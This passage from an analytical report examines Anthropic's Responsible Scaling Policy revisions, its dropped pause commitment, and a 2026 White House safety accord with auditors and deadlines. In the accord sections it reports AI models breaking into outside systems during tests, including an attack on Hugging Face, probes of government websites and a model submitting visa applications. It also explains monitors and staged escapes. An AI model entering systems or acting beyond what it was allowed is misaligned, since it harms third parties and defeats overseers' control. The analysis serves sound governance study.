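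### Anthropic's separate compliance framework

Anthropic keeps its voluntary policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, separate from the documents that address its legal duties. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it addressed the requirements of SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU Code through public documents, including the Frontier Compliance Framework. Version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, and Anthropic addresses SB 53's definition in "separate compliance frameworks".

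This is to be expected if the vagueness argument is right. A company that can be fined for breaking its framework has a reason to limit the document it files under the law to goals it is sure it can achieve, and to keep its more ambitious plans elsewhere. If the separation holds up legally, Anthropic could miss a goal in its voluntary policy without violating SB 53.

Anthropic could have separated its voluntary policy from its legal framework for reasons other than avoiding liability. It says it wants to keep the voluntary policy focused on the most important measures rather than "expand it to address every obligation we face". The laws also require material that would clutter a policy about catastrophe, such as procedures for reporting incidents. And a separate voluntary policy could set more difficult goals, because the company would not risk a fine for missing them.

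The separation may not protect Anthropic. SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks, and the attorney general could argue that the Responsible Scaling Policy is one. Even if that argument failed, the ban on misleading statements would still apply to what a company says about how it manages catastrophic risk, including in a document it calls voluntary.

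## Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment in February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens with "a public commitment" not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. If Anthropic lacked the required safeguards and could find no adequate substitute, the policy required it to withdraw or delete the model and pause training of comparable ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, contains neither that opening sentence nor a general duty to take those steps.

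Anthropic's old pause commitment had an exception. Since October 2024, the policy had allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. GovAI calls this an "escape clause" and concludes that every commitment in the old policy was conditional in principle, but that Anthropic let people believe the pause commitment was binding. Holden Karnofsky, whose 2024 example of an if-then commitment ended in a pause, led the rewrite of the policy. According to GovAI, Karnofsky said the biggest change in version 3.0 was the move away from "implied" pause commitments, while others argue that the commitment was stronger than "implied" suggests.

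### What Anthropic will do alone

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significant help for people with basic training to make chemical or biological weapons | Keep the ASL-3 protections or better ones | A strong argument that individuals and small teams do not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
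| Significant help for expert-backed teams to make new weapons far worse than COVID-19 | Extend those protections to more uses; advise policymakers | The same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with security near RAND's level 4 |
| Models with enough access and skill to commit high-stakes sabotage | Describe abilities, monitoring and risk in public reports | A strong argument that the models will not do so |
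| Models that automate or dramatically accelerate research | Security projects, monitoring of internal work, alignment tests, reports with outside review | A strong argument that covers state-backed attackers, malicious insiders up to the chief executive, and the models themselves |

The two columns are nearly the same in the first row, because Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation. They differ widely in the last row, where Anthropic's plan is a list of activities that it could complete in full without being able to make the argument it recommends. Anthropic writes that it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced".

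GovAI points out that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard it already had. The changes weakened or removed commitments about the future. Security against theft by states is now only a recommendation. The policy no longer covers radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic did not explain why. The policy also no longer requires testing at each fourfold increase in effective compute.

### Risk Reports and outside reviewers

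Anthropic replaced the pause commitment with a promise to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all of its public models and any internal model that could pose significant risks beyond those of the public models. Anthropic must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards, state whether it has crossed a threshold and whether it meets its own recommendation for the industry, and explain why the benefits justify the risk. It published the first report with version 3.0 of the policy. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes sections on unreleased models and on changes to the policy.

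In these reports, Anthropic could state that a model has crossed a threshold, that its safeguards fall short of what the company recommends, and that the company is releasing it anyway. Such a statement would be consistent with version 3.0, whereas under version 2.2 it would usually have meant admitting a breach.

External review is required only when a report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the research-automation threshold, and the public version is so heavily redacted that readers could not judge its conclusions. No model met the first condition in February. A report on a model just below the threshold therefore needs no outside reviewer, even if it is too heavily redacted for the public to check.

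Reviewers must have experience of evaluating dangerous capabilities, and neither they nor their organisation may have a financial interest in Anthropic. They receive a nearly complete report within a week of the board receiving its copy, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They may criticise the company's conduct as well as its reasoning. However, Anthropic does not have to follow their advice or wait for the review before proceeding.

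### When a decision rests on marginal risk

Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. But the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report if marginal risk plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, for instance because Anthropic thinks a model is dangerous but adds little to the danger from its rivals' models.

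If Anthropic also judges that the industry as a whole poses a high level of risk, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how much this comparison mattered, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

This is a stronger check than OpenAI or Google DeepMind has adopted, since both can give weight to rivals' models in an ordinary release decision without telling anyone. However, the two officers whose power the rule limits will presumably be the first to decide whether the role was "major". The approval is also tied to a periodic report, so it is unclear how the rule works for a model that Anthropic releases between reports.

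### The three scenarios in Appendix A

What remains of the pause commitment is in an appendix on competitors, which describes three situations.

1. Anthropic is in the lead. It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor is close. It will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
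2. Competitors have strong safety measures. Anthropic has "strong evidence" that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make such an argument. It will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it does.
3. A competitor has a better safeguard. If Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost, it will make "a significant effort" to match it, but "will not necessarily delay".

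Anthropic therefore promises to delay if it is well ahead, or if every other developer near the frontier is careful. It makes no such promise for a close race with a careless rival, which is the situation it says it expects and wrote the new policy to prepare for. A single careless rival would release Anthropic from the second promise, even if three other companies with highly capable models could show that the risk was contained.

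The revised policy also favours Anthropic when the evidence is uncertain. Since version 2.0, the company had had to treat a model as dangerous unless it could show otherwise. Under Appendix A, it has to delay only if it has clear or strong evidence, and it warns that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies.

Both promises to delay also cover only highly capable models. A model that could help design a pandemic weapon but could not speed up research much would trigger neither.

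### Anthropic's argument

In a post on the day of the change, Anthropic said one reason was that capability thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

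Uncertainty about whether a model has crossed a threshold is a real difficulty, but it doesn't by itself justify dropping the pause. Anthropic faced the same uncertainty with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. The uncertainty becomes a bigger problem as the safeguards become more burdensome, because a precautionary rule might then halt the company for a long time over a harmless model. GovAI adds that a burdensome duty gives a company a reason not to admit that it has crossed a threshold. Having an outside body decide whether the company had crossed it would have been another remedy for that.

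Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would provide evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead, it writes, policy shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and safety gained no "meaningful traction at the federal level". The laws of California and New York fit this description, as they require companies to publish frameworks but not to hold back dangerous models. GovAI agrees with Anthropic's account but replies that a company that believes it should lobby harder for strong regulation than Anthropic had. Even if governments are slow to act, restraint by one company may still be useful, though that company would bear the burden alone.

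Anthropic also claims that no company can achieve the highest safeguards by itself. It cites RAND's judgement that level 5 security, meant to stop the most capable states, is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. This evidence is only partly relevant because, according to GovAI, the commitment that Anthropic moved into its recommendations corresponded to level 4, which is also roughly the level version 3.0 recommends for automated research. In any case, a pause commitment is meant for when a company cannot put the safeguards in place. If they are impossible, the pause is longer and costs more, but the model is no less dangerous. Anthropic does deserve some credit for rejecting the easier option of defining the higher safeguards loosely enough to meet them.

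Anthropic's case for removing the commitment depends mostly on the claim that pausing alone could make the world less safe. The company argues that if it stopped and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. This argument holds only if Anthropic is more careful than the companies that would overtake it and the pause is long enough for them to do so. It also requires that Anthropic's absence not slow the race much and that its example not lead anyone else to act.

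GovAI thinks the collective action problem is real, but argues that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic considered the risks serious, and might have prompted others to act. Later events suggest that short pauses are feasible. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for part of August 2026 and still released Astra in early September. Anthropic announced a six-week delay that November (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Those delays lasted only weeks, though, and a company that could not reach level 4 security might have to stop for years.

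Any company that considers itself more responsible than its rivals could also make this argument. All of them may see themselves this way, and if they all accept the argument, none will pause. Anthropic concedes that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen".

### Withdrawn before it cost anything

A harsher reading is that Anthropic withdrew the promise just as it was about to become hard to keep. The dates give this some support. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the change, Anthropic wrote that it was "becoming increasingly difficult" to rule out confidently that its models had crossed the lower of its two research thresholds, though it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not. Version 3.0 then removed that threshold. In its announcement, Anthropic said it was restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels".

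Crossing that threshold would not have forced a pause, however. It required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written case explaining how the company had dealt with the risk of misaligned models. On the same day, Anthropic voluntarily published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. The more demanding duties applied at the next thresholds, for state weapons programmes and for dramatic acceleration of research. The critics therefore seem right that Anthropic made the change because it expected the commitment to become burdensome, since the company more or less says so. It is disputed whether Anthropic acted in bad faith by withdrawing the promise or was being candid in admitting that it would not have kept it.

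In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic now has "almost no meaningful commitments at all around decisions about model releases". Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself what counts as one. This objection is fair for ordinary releases, but less so where the board and the Trust have to approve. In the LessWrong version of the post, Mowshowitz identified those approval requirements, the reports and the roadmap as the commitments that seem to matter most.

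Two GovAI researchers began with a rather negative view of the change and ended with a more favourable one. They saw three options for Anthropic. It could keep the commitment and pause, and fall behind. It could keep the commitment and use its escape clause, which would tempt Anthropic to understate its marginal risk. The researchers preferred the third option, which was to drop the commitment openly and add other measures.

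They valued the reporting on internal models, the explanations of why Anthropic goes ahead, and the promise to match rivals' better safeguards. But they thought Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that some people had lost trust in its promises. They worried less than others about the removal of the pause commitment, partly because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause. This defence is awkward because it implies that the public had relied on a promise that informed observers did not believe.

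Anthropic also had options between keeping the commitment and removing it. GovAI suggests minimum staffing for safety goals, or board approval before the release of any model above a certain capability level. Anthropic could also have promised a pause of fixed length, which would have sent the signal without giving up its position indefinitely.

GovAI also feared that other companies would weaken their promises without adopting the added transparency. Six weeks later, Meta changed its response to a high risk to "Deploy with mitigations", which is consistent with this fear. But Google had removed its explicit hold in September 2025, five months before Anthropic's change, and its April 2026 revision was stricter overall.

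### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), effective 2 April, added that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" even outside the scenarios in Appendix A. Anthropic described this as a clarification, since it had always been free to pause. The added sentence places no duty on Anthropic, and "consider" is on the third rung of Zhu's ladder.

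Two less prominent edits weakened the reports. In version 3.0, Anthropic had promised comments from "separate internal reviewers", but in version 3.1 it promises only to "solicit comprehensive internal feedback". Anthropic also now has to cover an internal model only if it is significantly riskier than the models in an earlier Risk Report, rather than significantly riskier than its public models. An internal model more dangerous than anything on the market could therefore go unreported if an earlier report had covered one just as dangerous. Models used for large-scale, fully autonomous research must still be covered in either case. The changelog lists the new wording on feedback but not the new scope.

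The clearest improvement came in version 3.2, on 29 April. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can now demand an external review of all or part of a Risk Report, even if the two conditions for a compulsory review are not met. The Trust also receives regular briefings and must approve the choice of reviewers; previously, Anthropic only consulted it on that choice. However, the review it requests may be private, and the Trust has no general power to stop a release.

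Anthropic rewrote the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons in version 3.3, on 26 May. A model now reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model, in place of one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, to do the whole job from design to dissemination. "Significant help" is no longer enough, which makes the threshold harder to reach. But the weapon now has to be only about as harmful as COVID-19, whereas before it had to be far more harmful. Anthropic also compares the model with the AI available in 2023, so that progress in other AI models cannot make it look harmless. The new wording is more precise, but it is hard to tell whether it is stricter overall.

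The research-automation threshold changed twice. Version 3.0 kept the existing measure of dramatic acceleration, two years of progress in one. Under version 3.1, Anthropic crosses it in either of two ways:

- its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers, at no more than five times the cost
- AI progress doubles, compared with what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase

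The second test measures progress itself, so doubling the productivity of researchers would not necessarily be enough.

In version 3.4, Anthropic added the requirement that progress be twice the fastest sustained pace it has seen without significant help from AI. If AI tools kept progress constant when it would otherwise have slowed to half its old rate, that doubling could count under version 3.1 but does not under version 3.4. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might simply continue, whereas the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. This reasoning is coherent, but the change also narrows the compulsory external review and both promises of delay, because all three depend on this threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic nevertheless decided in November 2026 that it had met the threshold, based on models it expected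 to build.

Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, also reduced the number of people who see a full Risk Report. Anthropic had promised the unredacted text to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises that text to at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted version to the rest, because some of the material is highly sensitive and the company is growing. The policy relies on employees who have read the full text to object if the public version hides too much. It does not specify how Anthropic chooses these readers, though 200 may be enough for that purpose.

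The same revision lets Anthropic divide an external review among several reviewers, so no single outsider has to see the whole report. But Anthropic must now acknowledge each redaction, and it aims to give a brief reason for each. Anthropic's policy page still listed version 3.4 as current when it was updated on 2 December.

### The roadmap's first eight months

Anthropic calls the items in its Frontier Safety Roadmap public goals rather than "hard commitments". The original wording and dates below come from the company's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, an archive of goals it has finished or changed.

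| Goal | Target date | Outcome by 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Report on keeping customer data to detect misuse | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March; Anthropic decided against a follow-up goal |
| Begin one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two begun, as announced on 2 April |
| Plan and cost a highly secure research environment | 15 May 2026, moved to 30 September | "Broadly achieved", without matching physical security |
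| Prototype for checking which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Built |
| Policy proposals that scale with risk | 1 July 2026 | Declared met on 8 July |
| Systematic checks that Claude follows its constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly done, then retired |
| Find jailbreaks better than outside bounty hunters do | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October |
| Automated investigation of attacks; central monitoring of AI development | 1 January 2027 | Open |
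| Broad improvement of security | 1 July 2027 | Open; extended to data centres and hardware platforms |

The jailbreak goal has the best evidence. Anthropic compared an automated system with human bounty hunters on eight questions for each of three generations of its biological weapons classifiers. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and equalled it in the other. It did so within 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks or months. Anthropic ran this comparison itself and had not yet published a detailed account.

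The goal that Anthropic came closest to missing concerned Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave. In its October update, Anthropic wrote that it had tested its alignment arguments less extensively than it intended. It had also stopped routinely checking a sample of training data, because those checks found nothing that its existing reviews had missed. Anthropic retired the goal 18 days after the target date, and the archive lists it as "retired", though "partly missed" would be just as accurate.

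Anthropic postponed the secure research environment ten days before it was due, to speed up the broader security work. It had promised to avoid weakening goals simply because it could not achieve them, and a change of priorities arguably doesn't break that promise. Outsiders can't easily verify the reason for the delay, and GovAI had warned that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework".

The roadmap goals generally led to work, most of it on time. But Anthropic can miss, postpone or retire a goal and still release a model on schedule, whereas under the old policy a missing safeguard could stop a launch.

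Anthropic added two policy goals in October. It plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on evaluators who work inside AI companies. By 15 January 2027, it will publish another on controlling the pace of AI development, or explain why it has not.

### The six questions applied

| Question | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models and risks | Frontier models, including in training; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, AI research | Public models and riskier internal ones; chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models, automated research |
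| Trigger | Anthropic cannot show that a model is far enough below a threshold | The calendar for reports; a threshold or a rival's conduct for most other duties |
| Required action | Put the required safeguards or equivalents in place, or withdraw the model and pause | Keep ASL-3 protections and publish the risks; delay in two scenarios |
| Verb and exceptions | "Will" and "must"; competitor clause | "Will" for reports and existing protections; goals and industry recommendations not binding |
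| Who decides and checks | Two company officers; the board and Trust receive reports; yearly outside review of procedure | The same officers; board and Trust approval if marginal risk plays a major role; the Trust can demand external review |
| Changing the text | Board approval after consulting the Trust; public changelog | The same |

Suppose Anthropic has a model that could help a well-funded team build a new pandemic weapon, it has no safeguards that would stop such a team, and a careless rival has a similar model. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have had to withhold the model, or invoke the competitor clause, acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Under version 3.4, it could extend its existing protections to more uses, report that they fall short of its own recommendation, and release the model. If the rival's model was a major reason for the release, the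 board and the Trust would have to agree to it.

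## The White House accord of September 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a one-page set of voluntary safety commitments that President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. It covers how companies check their own safety controls and who else examines them. It does not include a pause commitment, and Anthropic had dropped its own seven months earlier.

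### A summer of break-ins

In the spring, the administration had considered a stricter draft executive order that would have given the government 90 days to review the most advanced models. Trump cancelled a signing event in May, and Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that America was ahead of China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". The order he signed in early June cut the review period to 30 days and left participation voluntary. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* cites a consultant who attributed the delay to industry pushback, including from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI. In early August, the leading developers met officials at the White House. The meeting produced another voluntary framework, which the government did not publish (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).

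Meanwhile, the companies were losing control of models during tests. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) cites Reuters reporting that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, which had by then contacted the FBI. By late September, Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude models entering outside systems without authorisation, and Meta and Google had disclosed incidents of their own. OpenAI's models had broken into or probed American and Australian government websites.

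Public alarm grew in September, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and published a post accusing the two companies of "gambling with our lives". *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the post went viral. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called in an essay for the industry to slow down, and promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Altman said OpenAI would match the promise. Musk and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, endorsed the essay without making similar commitments.

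Trump called the safety warnings a "hoax". On 19 September he announced plans for an "AI Force", but promised that his administration would "not in any way hinder or stifle" the industry's growth. An agreement on controls and audits suited that position better than one on the pace of development. It also avoided a legal problem, because four chatbot subscribers had already filed a proposed class action alleging that the companies broke antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown.

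### Six signatories and four layers

The signatories were Sundar Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. The White House's later statement lists Musk's company as SpaceX. All of the companies except xAI had signed the 2023 commitments. Microsoft and Amazon, which were among the first to sign in 2023, did not sign this accord.

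Trump published the text on his Truth Social account under the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. It also ensures that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
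2. An internal team. Staff check that "all of the controls, monitoring and detection are operating as intended" and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An external auditor or evaluator. Someone independent assesses whether the controls work.
4. A board committee. Independent directors receive reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and ensure that the company fixes what they find.

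The arrangement resembles the way a large company checks its accounts, using bookkeepers, internal auditors, an outside audit firm and an audit committee. Suppose a developer is testing a model's hacking ability in a sealed environment. In the first layer, a monitor should raise the alarm if the model reaches the internet. The internal team should check whether anyone switched the monitor on for that test, and the external auditor might stage an escape to test whether the monitor detects it. The committee should hear about any failure, even if the managers responsible would prefer to keep to the release schedule.

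This last step could have mattered at OpenAI, where two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face attack. Their warning would also have reached a board committee if the internal team had agreed with it and passed it on.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and share best practices. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into "laws or regulations", but the companies committed to them regardless. This is weaker than the equivalent passage from 2023, in which the companies expected regulation to replace their commitments.

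### No penalty, enforcer or power to stop a release

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and no government body is responsible for enforcing it. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact* (2026) found no mention of repercussions for a company that fails to honour it, and noted that companies appear free to choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private.

None of the four layers includes the power to stop a release. If an auditor reported that a company's monitoring missed half of all staged escapes, the committee would have to make sure the company fixed the monitoring. But the company could release the model in the meantime without breaking the accord, and the public might never learn of the report. A board can stop a release, but it could already do that before the accord. The accord lacks both the risk thresholds of the Seoul commitments, which all six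 companies had signed, and the promise to hold back a model that exceeds them.

The administration does have other ways to pressure companies. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request until the administration approved a broad launch in July. It argues that OpenAI had taken note of the government's use of export controls against Anthropic, which makes "voluntary" a doubtful description. A company might therefore hesitate to openly ignore a document the president had signed. However, this pressure depends on what the administration wants at the time, and Trump had just promised not to hinder the industry.

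### "Morally binding"

Trump called the accord "morally binding", compared it to "a constitution" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety thanks to Trump's leadership. Basu read this as treating the accord as mission accomplished. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". He was warmer at the meeting, where he said that "we can win safely" if the companies worked with the president, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

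Trump and Amodei probably both described the accord accurately. In it, the companies agreed to police themselves, and whether that is an achievement or a first step depends on whether one thinks anyone else needs to police them. The comparison to a constitution is harder to defend, since a constitution normally establishes who may overrule whom.

Some of the reaction outside the companies was favourable. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the commitment in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but said it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

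### The bill blocked the same day

Senators had been working on much stronger rules. A mid-September draft bill would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. It would also have overridden state AI laws, so companies would have exchanged rules like California's for a federal regulator that could block their models. The talks had stalled by the morning of the signing, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, thought it unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election.

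That same Tuesday, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a separate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, by unanimous consent. A single objection defeats such a request, and Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected. Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* that Warner promised to keep pushing for the bill but expected Congress to stay away until after the election.

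The objection does not show how the full Senate would have voted, but it meant that Congress had no binding alternative close to passing on the day the companies signed a voluntary accord. Vice President JD Vance said that day that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

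### The task force and its deadlines

On 4 October, Trump announced the leaders of the promised force, now called the Super Intelligence Force. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and its vice chairs include Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission. An incident involving Anthropic prompted the force's first action. A model under test had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman quoted in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the force told developers to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

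The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period to work out how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's council of science advisers. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists the three subjects as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability".

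The accord had no dates. On 3 December, after the force met the six companies, the White House published five commitments that apply to each company. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Due by | What each company has to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a safety monitoring team among its own staff |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
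| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap, with dates, for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to convene independent directors, as a board committee, to check compliance |

The dates make the accord easier to check. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's judgement that the meeting "adds heft" to a nonbinding agreement, which seems fair. By early January, anyone can ask each company to name its auditor, and a company that has none will have missed a deadline it accepted four weeks earlier. But if a company refuses to answer, outsiders won't know whether it met the deadline. The roadmap is the only item on the list that a company must announce.

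The commitments also vary in how much they require. OpenAI already has its Safety Advisory Group and Anthropic its Responsible Scaling Officer, so neither may need to do much to form an internal team. The board committee only has to "aim" to meet, a verb on the second rung of Zhu's ladder. Most importantly, the companies must hire auditors by a certain date but have no deadline for finishing an audit. A company could sign a contract on 31 December and still have no findings a year later.

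The order is also a little odd, because the auditors arrive a month before the minimum standards do. They could spend January learning how a company works. They could even help it write better standards, but they would then be checking their own work later.

### Who writes the standards and picks the auditors

The December commitment refers to minimum "internal" standards, which suggests that each company writes its own. But the signatories also agreed to meet and establish standards together, so a common text remains possible. The force agreed the deadlines with the companies, but neither the accord nor the December list requires the companies to get its approval for the standards. The force's 120 days run until about 12 February 2027, nearly two weeks after the standards are due, so the companies may finish writing them before the government has decided what it wants.

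The companies hire the auditors and presumably pay them. Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, so this need not make an audit worthless. But financial auditors apply accounting rules that the client did not write, and investors can read their opinion. An AI auditor under the accord might instead apply the company's own standard, in a report that investors cannot read. If that standard requires little, the auditor can truthfully report that the company meets it.

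Two new California laws may eventually help with part of this problem. In early September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up state systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors. A signatory could choose a certified evaluator, although the accord does not require one. Anthropic's own policy has rules on the independence of its external reviewers, but no rules that specific have emerged for auditors under the accord.

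### The accord beside the 2023 commitments

| | White House commitments, 2023–24 | Accord, with the December 2026 dates |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Seven companies at first, sixteen in the end | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI (SpaceX) and Nvidia |
| Subjects covered | Eight commitments, from testing for weapons risks to marking AI-generated content | Controls on capabilities and alignment; cyber, biological and chemical risks; models that enter systems in unintended ways |
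| Outside checking | Outside experts help to attack new models; nobody checks compliance | An external auditor assesses whether the controls work |
| Deadlines | None | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027, but none for completing an audit |
| Duration | Until regulation covers substantially the same issues | No end date announced; the text mentions possible future laws |

The accord is firmer than the 2023 commitments about what it expects companies to check. Companies promised in 2023 to test each major new model, and they now promise to monitor models both during training and after release. The new promise covers the period when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, when a promise about public releases would not have helped. The clause about models entering systems in unintended ways is also more specific than anything in the 2023 text about a company's own models misbehaving.

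The accord also strengthens outside checking, at least on paper. The new auditors are supposed to look for failures in the company, whereas the experts of 2023 looked for dangers in a model. A company with careless staff can pass the earlier kind of test if its model is fairly harmless. A board committee must now also make sure that the company fixes the problems the auditors find.

The public gets less from the accord, however. It has no equivalent of the 2023 promise of a report on every significant release. It also has no separate layer for protecting model weights, rewarding people who report flaws, or addressing societal harms such as bias. The companies' other promises and the state laws fill some of these gaps. But Wang and colleagues could not repeat their 2024 scoring on the accord, because that scoring relied entirely on what companies had published.

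The group is also smaller, with eleven of the sixteen earlier signatories missing. The absence of a company such as Adobe hardly matters, but that of Microsoft and Amazon matters more because both develop frontier models and have their own safety frameworks.

How demanding the accord is will depend on the standards due in January. One company might write that it will log every action of any model with access to tools, test its monitors each month with staged escapes, and suspend a training run if the monitors miss more than one in twenty. An auditor could check each of these commitments and find that the company had broken one. Another company might write that it maintains monitoring appropriate to the risk, which would give its auditor very little to measure. Both companies would have met the deadline, and outsiders will not be able to tell which has the stricter standard unless the companies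 publish their standards, which the December list does not require.

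## Anthropic's research-automation threshold and delay in November 2026

On 10 November 2026, six weeks after signing the accord, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the research-automation threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. By the end of the month it had delayed its next large training run. The policy did not require the delay, and it required almost nothing else that Anthropic did that month.

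### Two ways to meet the threshold

Under version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic meets the threshold if its models could replace its research staff at no more than five times the cost. It also meets the threshold if it observes or expects the rate of AI progress to double, as long as automation plausibly explains much of the doubling and progress seems likely to accelerate further. Anthropic measures the doubling against whichever is faster, the rate it would expect without significant help from AI or the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.

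Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. Because each year's gains multiply those of the year before, this squares the annual gain. In the policy's example, computing power triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for an "effective scaleup" of 3 × 3, or ninefold. A company progressing at double the rate would achieve 9 × 9, or 81-fold, in one year.

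By the same numbers, doubling researchers' productivity may not be enough. If AI doubles the rate of algorithmic progress, algorithms improve ninefold in a year. With computing power still growing threefold, the total is 27-fold, or a year and a half of normal progress. To reach 81-fold with the same growth in computing power, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, which is three years of algorithmic progress in one.

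### The August report and the factor of 1.97

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company wrote that Claude produced a "large majority" of the code merged into its production systems, and that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low". According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, the company seemed noticeably less confident than before because the models had saturated its best task-based tests. Once models score near the maximum, a test can no longer show how far they are from a threshold, so the overall pace of progress becomes more important as evidence.

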